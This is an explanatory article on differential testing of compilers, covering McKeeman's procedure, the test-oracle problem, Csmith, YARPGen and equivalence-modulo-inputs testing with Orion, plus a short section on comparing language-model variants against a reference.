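# Differential testing of compilers, and whether comparing model variants can reveal safety regressions

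## How can programs check one another when nobody knows the right answer?

Differential testing finds software faults by giving the same input to two or more systems that should behave alike and investigating any difference between their results. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, gave the method its name after several years of using it on compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. Compilers are still its best-known use. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported more than 325 previously unknown errors after three years of comparing C compilers on randomly generated programs. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program. The method has since spread to the software that runs language models.

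### What a compiler does

A compiler translates the source code a programmer writes into machine code a processor can run. Most compilers do this in three stages, which Lattner's *LLVM* explains using the design of LLVM, the open-source toolkit behind the C compiler Clang. The front end reads the source, checks it for errors and builds a tree that represents its structure. The middle end, or optimizer, rewrites the program into an equivalent one that should run faster or take less space. It usually works on an intermediate representation, a simplified language that isn't tied to the source language or any one processor. The back end turns the result into instructions for a particular machine.

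The middle end runs a series of passes, each of which looks for one kind of improvement, and the user chooses the series by setting the optimization level. In LLVM 2.8, Clang ran no passes at -O0 and 67 at -O3. Some rewrites are tiny, such as replacing X − X with 0. This is always right for integers, but Lattner notes that it may not hold for floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions, because infinity minus infinity gives a special "not a number" value. The compiler therefore has to check that even this rewrite is valid before applying it.

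Yang and colleagues describe most compiler optimizations as three steps. An analysis gathers facts about the program, a safety check uses those facts to decide whether a rewrite is allowed, and a transformation carries it out. A mistake in any step can change what the program does.

One version of LLVM miscompiled the condition `(x == 0) || (x < -3)`, which is true when x is 0 or below −3. A compiler can shorten "x equals a, or x is less than b" to "x is less than b" if a is less than b, because the second test then covers the first. That is not allowed here, because 0 is not less than −3. But LLVM's check compared the two constants as unsigned numbers, which turned −3 into a little over four billion. The compiler therefore treated 0 as the smaller number and dropped the first test. When x was 0, the condition evaluated to false instead of true.

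The other two parts also tend to fail silently. A version of GCC, the other large open-source C compiler, made a faulty transformation when it replaced a function call with the function's body, which changed a byte's value from 200 to −56. In LLVM, a faulty analysis of a loop that counts to 5 gave a final count of 1.

Safety checks were the most common source of errors in C compilers, and also in the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Shastry (2026), in *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler*, traced 11 of 25 errors to them. One of the 25 came from a rule that replaces multiplying X by 2 to the power Y with shifting X left by Y places. An automated prover had confirmed the rule, and the arithmetic is correct, but the rewrite also swapped the order in which the program computed X and Y. In Shastry's example,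 computing one of them wrote a stored value that the other read, so the program returned 2 instead of 8.

All of these are miscompilations, errors that turn a valid program into machine code that does the wrong thing. The compiler typically gives no warning, and the programmer will probably look for the fault in their own code.

### The oracle problem

To catch a miscompilation, a tester has to know what the compiled program should have printed. This requires a test oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. They also describe an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except in trivial cases.

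A tester can recognise a crash as a failure without knowing anything about the program because, as McKeeman puts it, "A crash is never the right answer". An engineer who writes a small test by hand works out the expected result at the same time, but handwritten tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Random programs reach odd combinations that nobody thought of, but they come without expected results. McKeeman's generator produced C programs of 500 to 600 lines, and one expression that he prints fills eleven lines with increments, casts and comparisons. A programmer can often guess what a sorting routine should return from its purpose, but this expression has no purpose, so the only way to work out its value is to carry out by hand every step that the computer would take. Saving the output and checking next month that it has not changed does not help much either, unless somebody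 knows that the saved output was right.

Elaine Weyuker described this problem in 1982. She pointed out that people write some programs to find answers they do not already know, so they cannot test these programs in the ordinary way, by comparing the output with a known result. She and a colleague, Davis, proposed a substitute they called a pseudo-oracle, which is a second program for the same task that another team writes independently, perhaps in another programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same input and compares their outputs.

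The second program isn't assumed to be correct, and it may well be the worse of the two. Comparing them is informative only if people who work separately seldom make the same mistake on the same input, which the method assumes. Writing a second version can cost as much as writing the first, but several teams have already written C compilers for other purposes, all to the same published standard.

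### McKeeman's procedure

McKeeman automated this so that it could run unattended. A master program generated a C program and sent it to several machines, each with its own compiler. Each machine compiled the program, ran the result and returned the output. An analyser then kept the test if the compiler under test had crashed or run forever. If a comparison compiler had done so, the analyser discarded the test, because nobody was there to debug the comparison compilers. It also kept the test if only some of the compiled programs ended abnormally, or if they all finished but their outputs differed. It discarded all other tests.

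For any usable compiler, the analyser discards nearly every test. McKeeman accepted this because a machine can run millions of tests, and even a few differences give the developers plenty to do. He described the method as using computer time in place of human effort, as particle physicists do when they sift millions of dull events for a few interesting ones. People look only at the tests that the analyser keeps.

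McKeeman named four difficulties, the first of which is the quality of the tests. A compiler's front end rejects random characters almost at once, so the rest of the compiler never runs. He therefore built his test generator up through seven levels. At level 1, random characters crashed one compiler because a line was too long for its memory buffer. At level 2, random but well-formed words exposed a compiler that could not read the hexadecimal number 1 if it had enough leading zeros. Comparing outputs became interesting only at level 4, where every variable is declared and every expression has a consistent type, because only then did some of the programs compile and run. At level 7, the programs look something like real ones and print enough of their variables for differences to show.

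The second difficulty is false alarms, where the variants differ but none is at fault. The C standard leaves many choices to the compiler and sets no requirements for undefined behaviour, so two correct compilers can give different results. They can also word the same error message differently.

A developer will not read 600 lines of gibberish, but a much shorter program within them usually exposes the same fault. To find it, McKeeman's system deleted a statement or changed a constant to 1, then compiled and ran the program again. It kept the change if the failure was still there and undid it otherwise. The system cycled through 23 such changes until none made any difference. This often took 10,000 compilations or more and typically left a program of a few lines.

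The last difficulty was that the compilers may need different hardware or operating systems. This was the easiest to solve, and took only shared folders and a few scripts to monitor them.

The system exposed new errors every day that it ran at DIGITAL, most of them in the comparison compilers. Developers were unenthusiastic, because a team with a long list of customer complaints has little use for more bug reports. One test, with 10,000 nested parentheses, also brought down a server that other people were using. McKeeman advised saving the method for software that is already in fairly good shape.

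### What the tester can see

When two variants run the same test, there are four possible situations.

| | Every output is right | At least one output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Variants agree** | No fault. The tester discards the test. | Both variants give the same wrong output. The tester discards the test. |
| **Variants differ** | False alarm: the rules allow more than one result. | A fault in at least one variant. The tester investigates and can find it. |

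The tester wants to know whether the programs' results are correct, but can observe only whether they agree. Only a disagreement gives the tester a reason to investigate, because when the programs agree, a correct result looks the same as a shared mistake.

One of the errors that Yang and colleagues found shows how easily a fault can land in the top right-hand cell. The version of GCC that shipped with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, with the two numbers stored in different formats, so that it returned true. This happened at every optimization level, so comparing -O0 with -O3 would not have revealed the error. Comparing Ubuntu's version with the standard GCC would have, because the error was absent without Ubuntu's modifications. Shastry accepts missing errors of this kind, such as those in a front end that both variants share,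 in exchange for a fully automatic oracle. *Soliduzz* (2026), a newer project on compilers for blockchain programs, adds an oracle that needs no second compiler or configuration, because a comparison can miss errors that both sides share.

When variants agree on a million tests in a row, disagreement is rare, but errors are rare only if the variants seldom give the same wrong answer.

When two variants disagree, the tester learns that one of them is wrong but not which one. A third can settle it by vote. Barr and colleagues give the general rule. Let *k* variants run the same test, and let *m*(*o*) be the number of them that produce output *o*. The test passes if the largest *m*(*o*) reaches a threshold *t*. Setting *t* = *k* requires unanimity, while setting *t* to half of *k*, rounded up, requires a majority. With three variants, that majority is two votes. With two variants, the threshold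 is one vote, which any result satisfies, so majority voting is only useful with at least three variants.

Majority voting comes from fault-tolerant computing, where a system runs several versions of a program and uses the output that most of them produce. Testers are more interested in the version that disagrees, because if a test program prints one number when compiled by two compilers and another when compiled by a third, the third compiler probably has the bug, and its developers get the report. McKeeman suggested measuring a compiler's quality by the number of votes it loses per million tests, with its developers free to prove the majority wrong.

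A majority vote is only a rule of thumb, so programs that share a wrong result might outvote a correct one. The rule has worked well for C compilers. Yang and colleagues never saw a vote without a clear winner, or a majority that shared a wrong result. But they were comparing separately written compilers. Three optimization levels of the Ubuntu compiler shared a wrong result and would have outvoted a correct compiler.

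The alternative to a vote is to pick one variant as the reference and trust it. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 AI agents wrote a C compiler from scratch, then got stuck on the Linux kernel because they all kept running into the same fault. Carlini then used GCC as the reference, with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to work, the fault was somewhere in the files compiled by the new compiler, and the script could hand more of them back to GCC to narrow it down. This method only required GCC to be much more reliable than the compiler under test, not proven correct.

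### From compilers to language models

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set during training. Developers can change a model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, or by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Without changing the weights, they can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's words. Each change makes a new variant and may affect when the model refuses a request. The oracle problem returns here because nobody can write down the one right reply to most prompts. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, attributes this to open-ended outputs, several valid answers, sensitivity to context and replies that vary from run to run, and adds that even human judges may disagree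 about what is correct. The original model is an obvious reference for checking a variant. Engineers already compare the software around models in this way. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) reports that about a fifth of the test oracles in vLLM, a library for running language models, are differential, often with the outputs of another library, Transformers, as the reference. But two different replies to a prompt can both be good, so a difference between two models is much weaker evidence of a fault than a difference between two compilers.

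## How does Csmith generate programs that have only one correct output?

A disagreement between two compilers points to a fault only if the C standard allows a single result for the test program. Csmith, the generator that Yang and colleagues built for their three-year study, produces such programs automatically. This is difficult because the 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. A program with undefined behaviour, such as following a null pointer (one that points to nothing) or letting a signed integer grow past its largest value, may print anything. Where behaviour is unspecified, the compiler may choose among several options, such as the order in which it computes the arguments of a function call, and need not choose the same one each time. A Csmith program must avoid all undefined behaviour, and its output must not depend on any unspecified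 choice.

One way to ensure that a program has only one correct output is to keep it very simple. Quest, an earlier generator by Lindig, only fills data structures with constants, passes them to functions and checks that they arrive intact. It found 13 errors. Yang and colleagues expected programs that mix more language features to find more errors, so they also wanted pointers, loops, nested structures and `goto` in their tests. Csmith is therefore 40,000 lines of C++, and most of its complexity comes from having to analyse each program while generating it.

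### From grammar to program

Csmith starts by making up some struct types, which group several values together. It then writes a first function from the top down, repeating these steps:

1. Choose a production, which is a grammar rule for what may come next. For a statement, the options include an assignment, an `if`, a `for` loop and a `return`. Csmith draws one at random from a table of probabilities and applies a filter, which rejects `continue` outside a loop, for instance, or a block that exceeds the user's limit on nesting. After a rejection it draws again.
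2. Choose a target if the production needs one, such as a variable to assign to or a function to call. Csmith takes an existing one or creates a new one on the spot.
3. Choose a type, if the grammar leaves it open.
4. Recurse. An assignment needs an expression on its right-hand side, which may contain smaller expressions, so Csmith repeats the process for each part.
5. Update the points-to facts, a record of the variables that each pointer could be pointing to once the new code has run.
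6. Run the safety checks. If the new code passes, Csmith commits it to the program. Otherwise it drops the code and rolls its records back.

If a call needs a function that does not exist yet, Csmith pauses writing the current function until it has written the new one. Yang and colleagues tuned the 80 probabilities by hand until the programs "looked right", with a balance between features such as arithmetic and bitwise operations, or loops and straight-line code. They wanted to test the optimizer, so they left out variety that a compiler removes before optimizing, such as redundant parentheses.

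The last function is `main`, which calls the first function, combines the final values of the global variables into a checksum, prints it and exits. A checksum is one number computed from many, so that a change in any of them will almost certainly change it. For example, one version of GCC miscompiled a loop so that a global variable ended up as 8 instead of 11, which would change the checksum. The checksum omits pointers because they hold memory addresses, and two correct compilers may put the same variable at different addresses. The checksum also can't reveal a wrong value that never reaches a global variable.

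Csmith has no way to predict the checksum without running the program, so the tester compares the checksums from several compilers or settings.

### The safety mechanisms

Csmith can avoid some hazards with simple rules. For example, it initializes every local variable near its declaration and forbids any `goto` that would skip the initialization, so no program reads an uninitialized variable. The other hazards depend on values known only at run time or on code elsewhere in the program.

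Signed arithmetic is one of these. Yang and colleagues found that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all treated `(x+1) > x` as always true, yet computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. Both answers are allowed, because the overflow is undefined. Csmith therefore replaces each operator that might overflow with a call to a wrapper function. A wrapper for addition could look like this:

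```c
int safe_add(int a, int b) {
    if ((b > 0 && a > INT_MAX - b) ||
        (b < 0 && a < INT_MIN - b))
        return a;        /* the sum would not fit */
    return a + b;
}
```

The test has to determine whether the sum would overflow before computing it. This is easy to get wrong, and several existing libraries for safe arithmetic executed undefined behaviour during their own checks.

For pointers, a run-time test catches null easily enough. But C has no portable test for a pointer to a local variable that has ceased to exist:

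```c
int *g;

void f(void) {
    int x = 1;
    g = &x;      /* Csmith allows this */
}

void h(void) {
    f();
    *g = 2;      /* x is gone, so Csmith rejects this */
}
```

Csmith solves this problem with its points-to facts, which give each pointer a set of possible targets. The set can include two special entries, "null" and "invalid". Once `f` returns, the set for `g` contains "invalid", and Csmith generates no code that follows or compares `g` until the program has pointed it somewhere else. Csmith could also have avoided the problem by never storing the address of `x` in `g`, but Yang and colleagues thought this too restrictive.

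The order in which a compiler evaluates the parts of an expression can change the result. Sequence points, such as the end of a statement, are the only moments when C guarantees that earlier changes to variables have taken effect. Slides on a later generator, published by LLVM (2022), give the example `x = x++ + ++x`, with x starting at 1. Intel's compiler produced 5 and Clang produced 4, and neither was wrong, because the statement changes x more than once between sequence points.

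Csmith prevents this with an effect analysis. For each piece of code it keeps one set of locations that the code may read and another of locations that it may write, and it empties both at every sequence point. Suppose that it has written `p +` and is considering a call:

```c
p + func()       /* func may change p */
```

If p is 1 and `func` sets it to 10 and returns 0, the result is 1 or 10, depending on which side the compiler evaluates first. The read of p conflicts with the write, so Csmith discards the call and generates something else. It cannot get stuck, because it always has some chance of generating a constant, which conflicts with nothing. Assignments such as `x = x + 1` are an exception, because C allows the right-hand side to read the variable being assigned.

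Arrays need indices within their bounds, which Csmith ensures in several ways:

```c
int a[10];
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    a[i] = 1;            /* only the loop header changes i */
a[k % 10] = 2;           /* k is unsigned and can have any value */
```

The remainder after dividing by 10 is between 0 and 9, so the last line is safe for any k. When neither method works, Csmith adds code that checks the index against the array's length.

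Loops are awkward because code that was safe when Csmith wrote it can become unsafe later. Yang and colleagues give this example:

```c
int i;
int *p = &i;
while (...) {
    *p = 3;      /* safe on the first pass */
    ...
    p = 0;       /* makes p null for the second pass */
}
```

When Csmith adds `*p = 3`, p points to i, so the assignment is safe. The closing brace then adds a back-edge, a jump from the end of the loop to its start, so p can be null when the assignment runs again. Analysing the whole program before committing each statement would be slow, so Csmith checks each statement locally and runs the full analysis only when it closes the loop. If the analysis finds a problem, Csmith deletes code from the end of the loop until the program is safe again, which here means deleting only `p = 0`. This approach is about three times faster than running the full analysis every time.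 Csmith also analyses a function again at each place that calls it, since the same function can be safe in one place and unsafe in another.

### Limits of the guarantee

A Csmith program has only one correct output among compilers that make the same implementation-defined choices. C has a further 114 kinds of implementation-defined behaviour, such as the size of an `int`, where the compiler must make a choice, document it and keep to it. Yang and colleagues did not think that anyone could write realistic C programs that avoid all of these, so a Csmith program may correctly print different checksums on machines with 32-bit and 16-bit integers. They sorted the common targets into roughly three groups and compared compilers only within a group.

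Csmith's programs don't have to finish. About 10% of them apparently run forever, and the tester stops them after a time limit. Yang and colleagues could have generated only programs that end, but this would have required loops to have a rigid form. They would also have missed some of the compiler errors they found, which ended programs that should have kept running.

In 2011 Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, dynamic memory allocation, unions, recursion or function pointers. Leaving out some of these features makes the safety analysis easier. Without recursion, no function can call itself endlessly, and without dynamic memory allocation, Csmith can easily name every storage location for its pointer analysis. Yang and colleagues planned to add some of these features later. Floating point remained a problem for the whole field. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2023), in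 *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, knew of only two generators that had tried to test it properly. Csmith was not one of them, and neither had found much.

### What Csmith found

Yang and colleagues found more than 325 errors in three years of informal testing and reported them to 11 development teams. They reported 79 errors in GCC and 202 in LLVM. About two thirds of these 281 errors (186) were compiler crashes, which could be detected without comparing outputs. The safety mechanisms mattered most for the other 95, which were miscompilations.

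Compiler developers fixed most of the reported errors, and GCC's team ranked 25 as serious enough to block a release. In at least eight cases, application developers independently ran into the same miscompilation. Yang and colleagues estimate that each error cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries.

Frequent errors hide rare ones until somebody fixes them, so testing went best when developers fixed bugs quickly. LLVM's developers often took only hours, so the two totals do not show that LLVM was the worse compiler. Commercial compilers got much less attention. Csmith found crashes and miscompilations in each one within a few hours, but the vendors were not welcoming, so Yang and colleagues mostly reported a few bugs and moved on.

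In a more controlled experiment, Yang and colleagues compiled one million programs with 11 versions of GCC and 10 of LLVM, at five optimization levels (-O0, -O1, -O2, -O3 and -Os, which aims for small code). This took 20 machines about a week and a half. The table gives the percentage of programs for which the compilers generated wrong code.

| Compiler | Oldest version | Worst version | Newest version |
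|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 3.0.0: 0.0416% | 4.1.0: 0.0426% | 4.5.0: 0.0054% |
| LLVM | 1.9: 0.2058% | 2.4: 7.542% | 2.8: 0.0002% |

LLVM 2.8 failed on about two programs in a million. Yang and colleagues measured the rate of failing programs rather than the number of compiler errors because they had no automatic way to tell which failures shared a cause. A single error triggered by many programs could account for most of the peak in LLVM 2.4. The low rates at the end show that LLVM 2.8 handled Csmith's programs very well, but they probably overstate how well it handled other programs, because the developers had been fixing errors that Csmith found.

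Yang and colleagues tested how program size affects the number of compiler crashes Csmith finds. They ran it for 24 hours in each of several size ranges, repeated this five times, and counted the distinct crashes. Programs averaging 81 KB, far longer than anything a person would write as a test, triggered the most. They suggest that large programs waste less time on starting the compiler and let more features interact. Beyond that size, slower analysis in Csmith and the compilers cancelled out these benefits. However, somebody has to shrink an 81 KB program before a developer will look at it.

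They also compared Csmith with four older generators, running each for a week on its own identical machine against the same compilers. Csmith exposed 86 distinct crashes. The group's extended version of Randprog, the program from which Csmith grew, exposed 33, the original Randprog 14, Quest 20 and McKeeman's generator 9. This clear win supports the decision to generate richer programs. But the comparison counted only crashes, so it shows little about how much the single correct output helped, since that matters mainly for miscompilations. McKeeman's generator could produce any legal C program, but it avoided only a small part of undefined behaviour, and only while shrinking a test, so many of the differences it found could be false alarms.

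### YARPGen

Csmith eventually stopped finding many new errors in GCC and LLVM, while other methods kept finding them. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, attribute this to the limits of the generator rather than to improvements in the compilers. Any generator tends to produce certain kinds of programs, and these never exercise some parts of a compiler. They also think that Csmith's wrappers contributed to the problem. An optimizer looks for patterns such as `(x | 5) ^ (x | 3)`, and may fail to recognise them when a safety check surrounds every operation.

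Their generator, YARPGen, needs no wrappers, because it keeps track of the actual value of every variable as it writes the program. The first version generates no loops in its standard form, so each statement runs at most once and the values are easy to follow. When an operation would be undefined, YARPGen replaces it with a similar one that is safe:

```c
a + b    becomes    a - b    /* if the sum would overflow */
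a / b    becomes    a * b    /* if b is 0 */
-a       becomes    +a       /* if a is the smallest integer */
```

The finished program contains ordinary arithmetic and no checks. YARPGen puts the initial values in a separate file so that the compiler can't work out all the values and reduce the whole program to a constant. The compiler processes the two files separately, so its optimizer has to allow for any initial values. Livinskii and colleagues tested the replacements on all 4-bit numbers and proved some of them correct at full size.

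Livinskii and colleagues added ways to make YARPGen's programs less alike. YARPGen may restrict part of an expression to bitwise operations, or reuse an earlier constant, because many optimizations depend on such patterns. It also randomly chooses the probabilities it uses to generate each program, so one program might have 85% of its variables in the smallest integer type and the next only 3%. To test the patterns, the researchers took nine known crashes in LLVM and ran YARPGen for 72 hours with the patterns and 72 hours without. Four of the crashes appeared only with the patterns and none appeared only without them, although two were more frequent without them.

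In two years, YARPGen found 83 errors in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler. Miscompilations made up 106 of these 221 errors, a larger share than Csmith had found in GCC and LLVM. However, YARPGen's total includes Intel's compiler, and only 9 of the 62 LLVM errors were miscompilations.

The 2023 version adds loops. Values in a loop normally change from one pass to the next, and following them all would take too long, so Livinskii and colleagues fill each input array with a single repeated value. If every element of `b` is 7, then `a[i] = b[i] + 134` does the same thing on every pass, and YARPGen only has to check it once. For more variety, it can use one value at even positions and another at odd positions, and check twice. The compiler again has to allow for any values. This version found 122 errors, including 66 in GCC and 28 in LLVM.

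Because YARPGen computes every value, it also produces the correct output. The 2023 version uses this output as a second test oracle, in addition to the comparison. This was useful for testing ISPC, an Intel compiler for a language that has no other compiler. One of the errors there affected every setting, so all the variants produced the same wrong output, and the error could be detected only by checking against the predicted output.

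A program with one correct output is still a poor test if it triggers few optimizations. Loop fusion, for example, merges two loops, but only if they are next to each other and run the same number of times. Random choices rarely produce such a pair, so YARPGen creates such pairs on purpose. Patterns of this kind triggered LLVM's loop optimizations about nine times as often on average. In *Targeted Testing of Compiler Optimizations via Grammar-Level Composition Styles*, Zhou, Limpanukorn and colleagues (2025) ran GrayC, a tool that modifies existing C programs, against LLVM at -O3 for four hours. GrayC left 47.5% of the optimization passes untested. Their own tool copies useful patterns from one set of programs into a second set, which can come from Csmith or YARPGen.

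Csmith is still useful alongside YARPGen because its programs are full of pointers and function calls, whereas YARPGen generates no pointer arithmetic and its random functions do not call one another. *Practical fuzzing for C/C++ compilers* (Stannard, 2024), a talk from the chip designer Arm, presents both as practical tools.

### Other languages

Similar generators now exist for many languages. *RVISmith* (2025) mentions some for OpenCL and Rust, and *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) adds Java and JavaScript. Most of the work in adapting the approach to a new language is finding where that language allows more than one result. *Gauntlet* (2020), a tool for the network-programming language P4, instead allows undefined behaviour in its programs and records which outputs it affects.

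Shastry's generator for Solidity, SolSmith, follows Csmith closely. (Another Solidity generator, *Solsmith* (2025), is a separate project.) Solidity does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and the compiler's two code generators use different orders. SolSmith therefore rejects any expression in which more than one part has side effects. A blockchain program can also check how much "gas", or prepaid computation, it has left. Optimized code uses less gas, so the result differs even when the compiler is right, and SolSmith leaves such values out of the comparison. A program also stops when its gas runs out, so it cannot loop forever.

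Shastry reports 25 miscompilations, 17 of them in the optimizers. SolSmith also caused 164 internal compiler errors, though it was not designed to look for them. Half of the miscompilations that he could date had been in the compiler for at least 134 days, including one for about six years and another for about seven. The rented computers cost a little under $15,000 over more than three years.

MLIR is a framework for building intermediate representations, and its users can add new operations at any time. Yang and colleagues could build the rules of C into Csmith, but nobody can write rules in advance for MLIR operations that do not exist yet. *MLIR-Smith* (Ates and Theodoridis, 2026) instead relies on the developers of each operation to supply a small function that generates it. The function for addition looks for two available numbers of the same type. If there are none, it reports failure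 and the generator tries another operation.

They used the programs to compare four compiler pipelines. One of them, DCIR, mishandled a conversion from a single bit to a 32-bit signed integer. The correct conversion copies the bit into all 32 places, which turns 1 into −1, but DCIR left it as 1. Its developers confirmed the error.

*MLIR-Forge* (Ates, Schaad and colleagues, 2026) turns the same approach into a general framework. One developer needed less than a week to build each of three generators, which found 9 groups of errors in MLIR, 15 in tools for WebAssembly (a format for running programs in web browsers) and 774 in DaCe, an optimizer for scientific computing. The 774 is not comparable with Csmith's 325, because a script grouped the failures by their error messages, and Ates and colleagues have worked through only three significant DaCe errors with its developers.

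The framework shortens development time, but it does not make the generated programs safe. Whoever writes a generator must still prevent division by zero and stop programs from reading memory before writing to it. Even a careful author can run into gaps in the language's specification. One MLIR program ran forever without optimization but finished with it, because the optimizer had removed an endless loop. This looked like a miscompilation, but MLIR's developers replied that the specification did not cover the case. They might declare such loops undefined, or allow the optimizer to delete them. Until they decide, the program has no single correct output.

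## How can a single compiler be tested by changing code that never runs?

A Csmith program has only one correct output, but the tester doesn't know what it is and so has to compare the outputs from at least two compilers or settings. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) proposed varying the program instead. If two different programs must print the same result, the tester can compile both with the same compiler and compare their outputs. This helps when a language has only one compiler.

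It is hard to find programs that differ in a useful way but are certain to produce the same output. Changing `x` to `x + 0` is safe, but Regehr points out in *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code* that the optimizer undoes such changes, so they test very little. More substantial changes are harder to justify because nobody has a general way to prove that two programs always produce the same output. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the outputs to match only on the inputs that the tester will use.

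### Equivalence modulo inputs

Let *P*(*i*) be the output of program *P* on input *i*. Two programs *P* and *Q* are equivalent modulo an input set *I* if

*P*(*i*) = *Q*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*.

*Q* is then an EMI variant of *P*. The definition assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input, and it allows the two programs to differ on inputs outside *I*. For example:

```c
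int p(int x) { if (x > 100) x = x / 3;  return x + 1; }
int q(int x) {                          return x + 1; }
```

These functions are equivalent modulo the inputs 5 and 20, but given 300, the first returns 101 and the second returns 301. An easy way to make EMI variants is to run a program on the chosen inputs, note which statements never run, and change only those.

The compiler has no information about which inputs the tester will use, so it has to produce code that is right for all of them. It therefore analyses the division in `p` along with everything else. Unexecuted code can affect which optimizations the compiler applies, because it can determine whether a function is short enough to copy into its caller or whether a variable might change inside a loop. The compiler may treat *P* and *Q* very differently, but their outputs on *I* must be the same. If the outputs differ, the compiler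 has miscompiled at least one of the two programs.

### Orion

Le and colleagues built a tool called Orion that does this for C. It takes a valid program, called the seed, and works as follows:

1. Compile the seed at -O0, with added code that records which lines run.
2. Run it on each input in *I*, and save the outputs and the record of executed lines.
3. Make an EMI variant by deleting unexecuted statements at random.
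4. Compile the EMI variant at each setting under test. Le and colleagues used five optimization levels, each for 32-bit and 64-bit machines.
5. Run each compiled program on *I* and report any output that differs from the saved one.

Orion repeats the last three steps about eight times for each seed.

A second algorithm deletes the code. It goes through the program's syntax tree, in which loops and `if` statements contain other statements. When it reaches a statement that never ran, it randomly either deletes the statement and everything inside it or keeps the statement and moves on to those inside. It always keeps a statement that ran, then moves on to any statements inside. Orion uses one deletion probability for statements that contain others and another for those that don't, and normally draws new random values for both after each deletion.

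The coverage tool works line by line, so it may mark the first line of a `for` loop as unexecuted because the loop never reached its update step, even though part of the body ran. Orion therefore deletes a statement marked as unexecuted only if nothing inside it ran.

Deleting unexecuted code cannot introduce undefined behaviour on the chosen inputs, so a valid seed gives valid EMI variants. This makes Orion, at about 1,500 lines of code, much simpler than Csmith. But Orion still needs valid seeds, and it got most of them from Csmith.

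### Two errors that deletion exposed

One seed came from GCC's own test suite. It fills in three structs, each holding three one-byte numbers, and passes them to a function that checks the values:

```c
struct tiny { char c, d, e; };      /* three bytes */

void f(struct tiny x, ...) {
    if (x.c != 10) abort();         /* the value is right, */
    if (x.d != 20) abort();         /* so abort never runs */
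    ...
}
```

There are ten such checks, and none of them triggers `abort`, which ends the program with an error. Orion deleted five of the calls to `abort`, which made the function small enough for Clang to inline (copy its body into the place that calls it). After inlining, one optimization loaded a struct with a single four-byte read, one byte more than the struct holds. Another optimization then treated this read as undefined behaviour because it went past the end of the struct, and left out the instructions that should have filled the struct in, so the compiled program aborted.

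Clang compiled the original test correctly only because the function was too long to inline. Adding the keyword `inline` to that function exposes the same error. The developer who fixed the error called it "very, very concerning when I got to the root cause".

The second example started as a Csmith program of 2,985 lines. This is a simplified version of the part that mattered:

```c
for (b = 4; b > -30; b--)
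    while (c)                       /* c is 0, so nothing below runs */
        for (;;) {
            b++;                    /* Orion deletes this line */
            e = a > 2147483647 - b;
            if (d) break;
        }
```

Without `b++`, the subtraction gives the same result on every pass through the innermost loop, so GCC tried to save time by computing it once, outside that loop. But it moved the subtraction too far, past `while (c)` and into the outer loop, which does run:

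```c
for (b = 4; b > -30; b--) {
    t = 2147483647 - b;             /* now runs on every pass */
    while (c) ...
}
```

On the sixth pass `b` is −1, and the result is too large for a signed integer. The original program never performs this subtraction. GCC introduced the overflow, then treated it as undefined behaviour in the program. A compiler may assume that a valid program never overflows, which here implies that `b` never reaches −1, let alone −30, so the test that ends the loop looks unnecessary. The compiled program ran forever when it should have stopped almost at once.

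In both cases the unexecuted code had kept an error from appearing. rgrig (2014), in *PLDI 2014 — Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, shows the same effect with a smaller loop, where adding one statement that never runs stops the faulty chain of optimizations.

### What Orion found

In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports for GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 as separate errors, marked 35 as duplicates and did not respond to the other 13. By March 2014, developers had fixed 110. Of the confirmed errors, 95 were miscompilations, 33 were crashes and 19 made the compiler hang or run very slowly. In one slow case, Clang took minutes to compile a program of about 20 lines that GCC compiled in 0.19 seconds.

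Miscompilations made up about two thirds of the total, whereas most of Csmith's reports had been crashes. Le and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of steering random generation towards the optimizer. Regehr, who helped build Csmith, disagrees. He says Csmith's whole purpose was to test the optimizer, and that his group reported fewer miscompilations because they reported only one at a time to avoid duplicates, and developers took longer to fix miscompilations than crashes. He also thinks the distinction can be superficial, since the same kind of mistake causes a crash if a developer happened to add an internal check that catches it, and wrong code otherwise.

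Regehr proposed giving Csmith alone and Csmith with EMI the same testing budget to see which found more or better errors. This comparison would still favour EMI somewhat, because GCC and LLVM had by then become fairly resistant to plain Csmith programs. Orion found errors that years of earlier testing had missed, but its totals do not show that it was better than Csmith for a compiler that had not been tested with either tool.

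### Does the method work on real code?

Le and colleagues presented EMI's use of real code as one of its main advantages, because errors found that way are more likely to affect actual software. But only one of their 195 reports came from an open-source project, a version of the compression program gzip that crashed GCC. Three came from compiler test suites, and the other 191 came from Csmith programs.

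The test suites were soon exhausted because their programs are short and contain few unexecuted statements to delete. Le and colleagues also tried Orion on larger projects, namely the nine C programs in a standard set of integer benchmarks, a computer algebra system and a small C compiler called tcc. They found many inconsistencies but could not cut these programs down to something short enough to report, because the code was spread over many files. One unreduced case was an apparent GCC miscompilation of a version of tcc.

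So the low count does not mean that real code exposes few errors. But the unreported inconsistencies are only weak evidence that it exposes many, because some could have been false alarms. Regehr notes that many real C programs execute undefined behaviour, and it is hard to show that a particular one does not.

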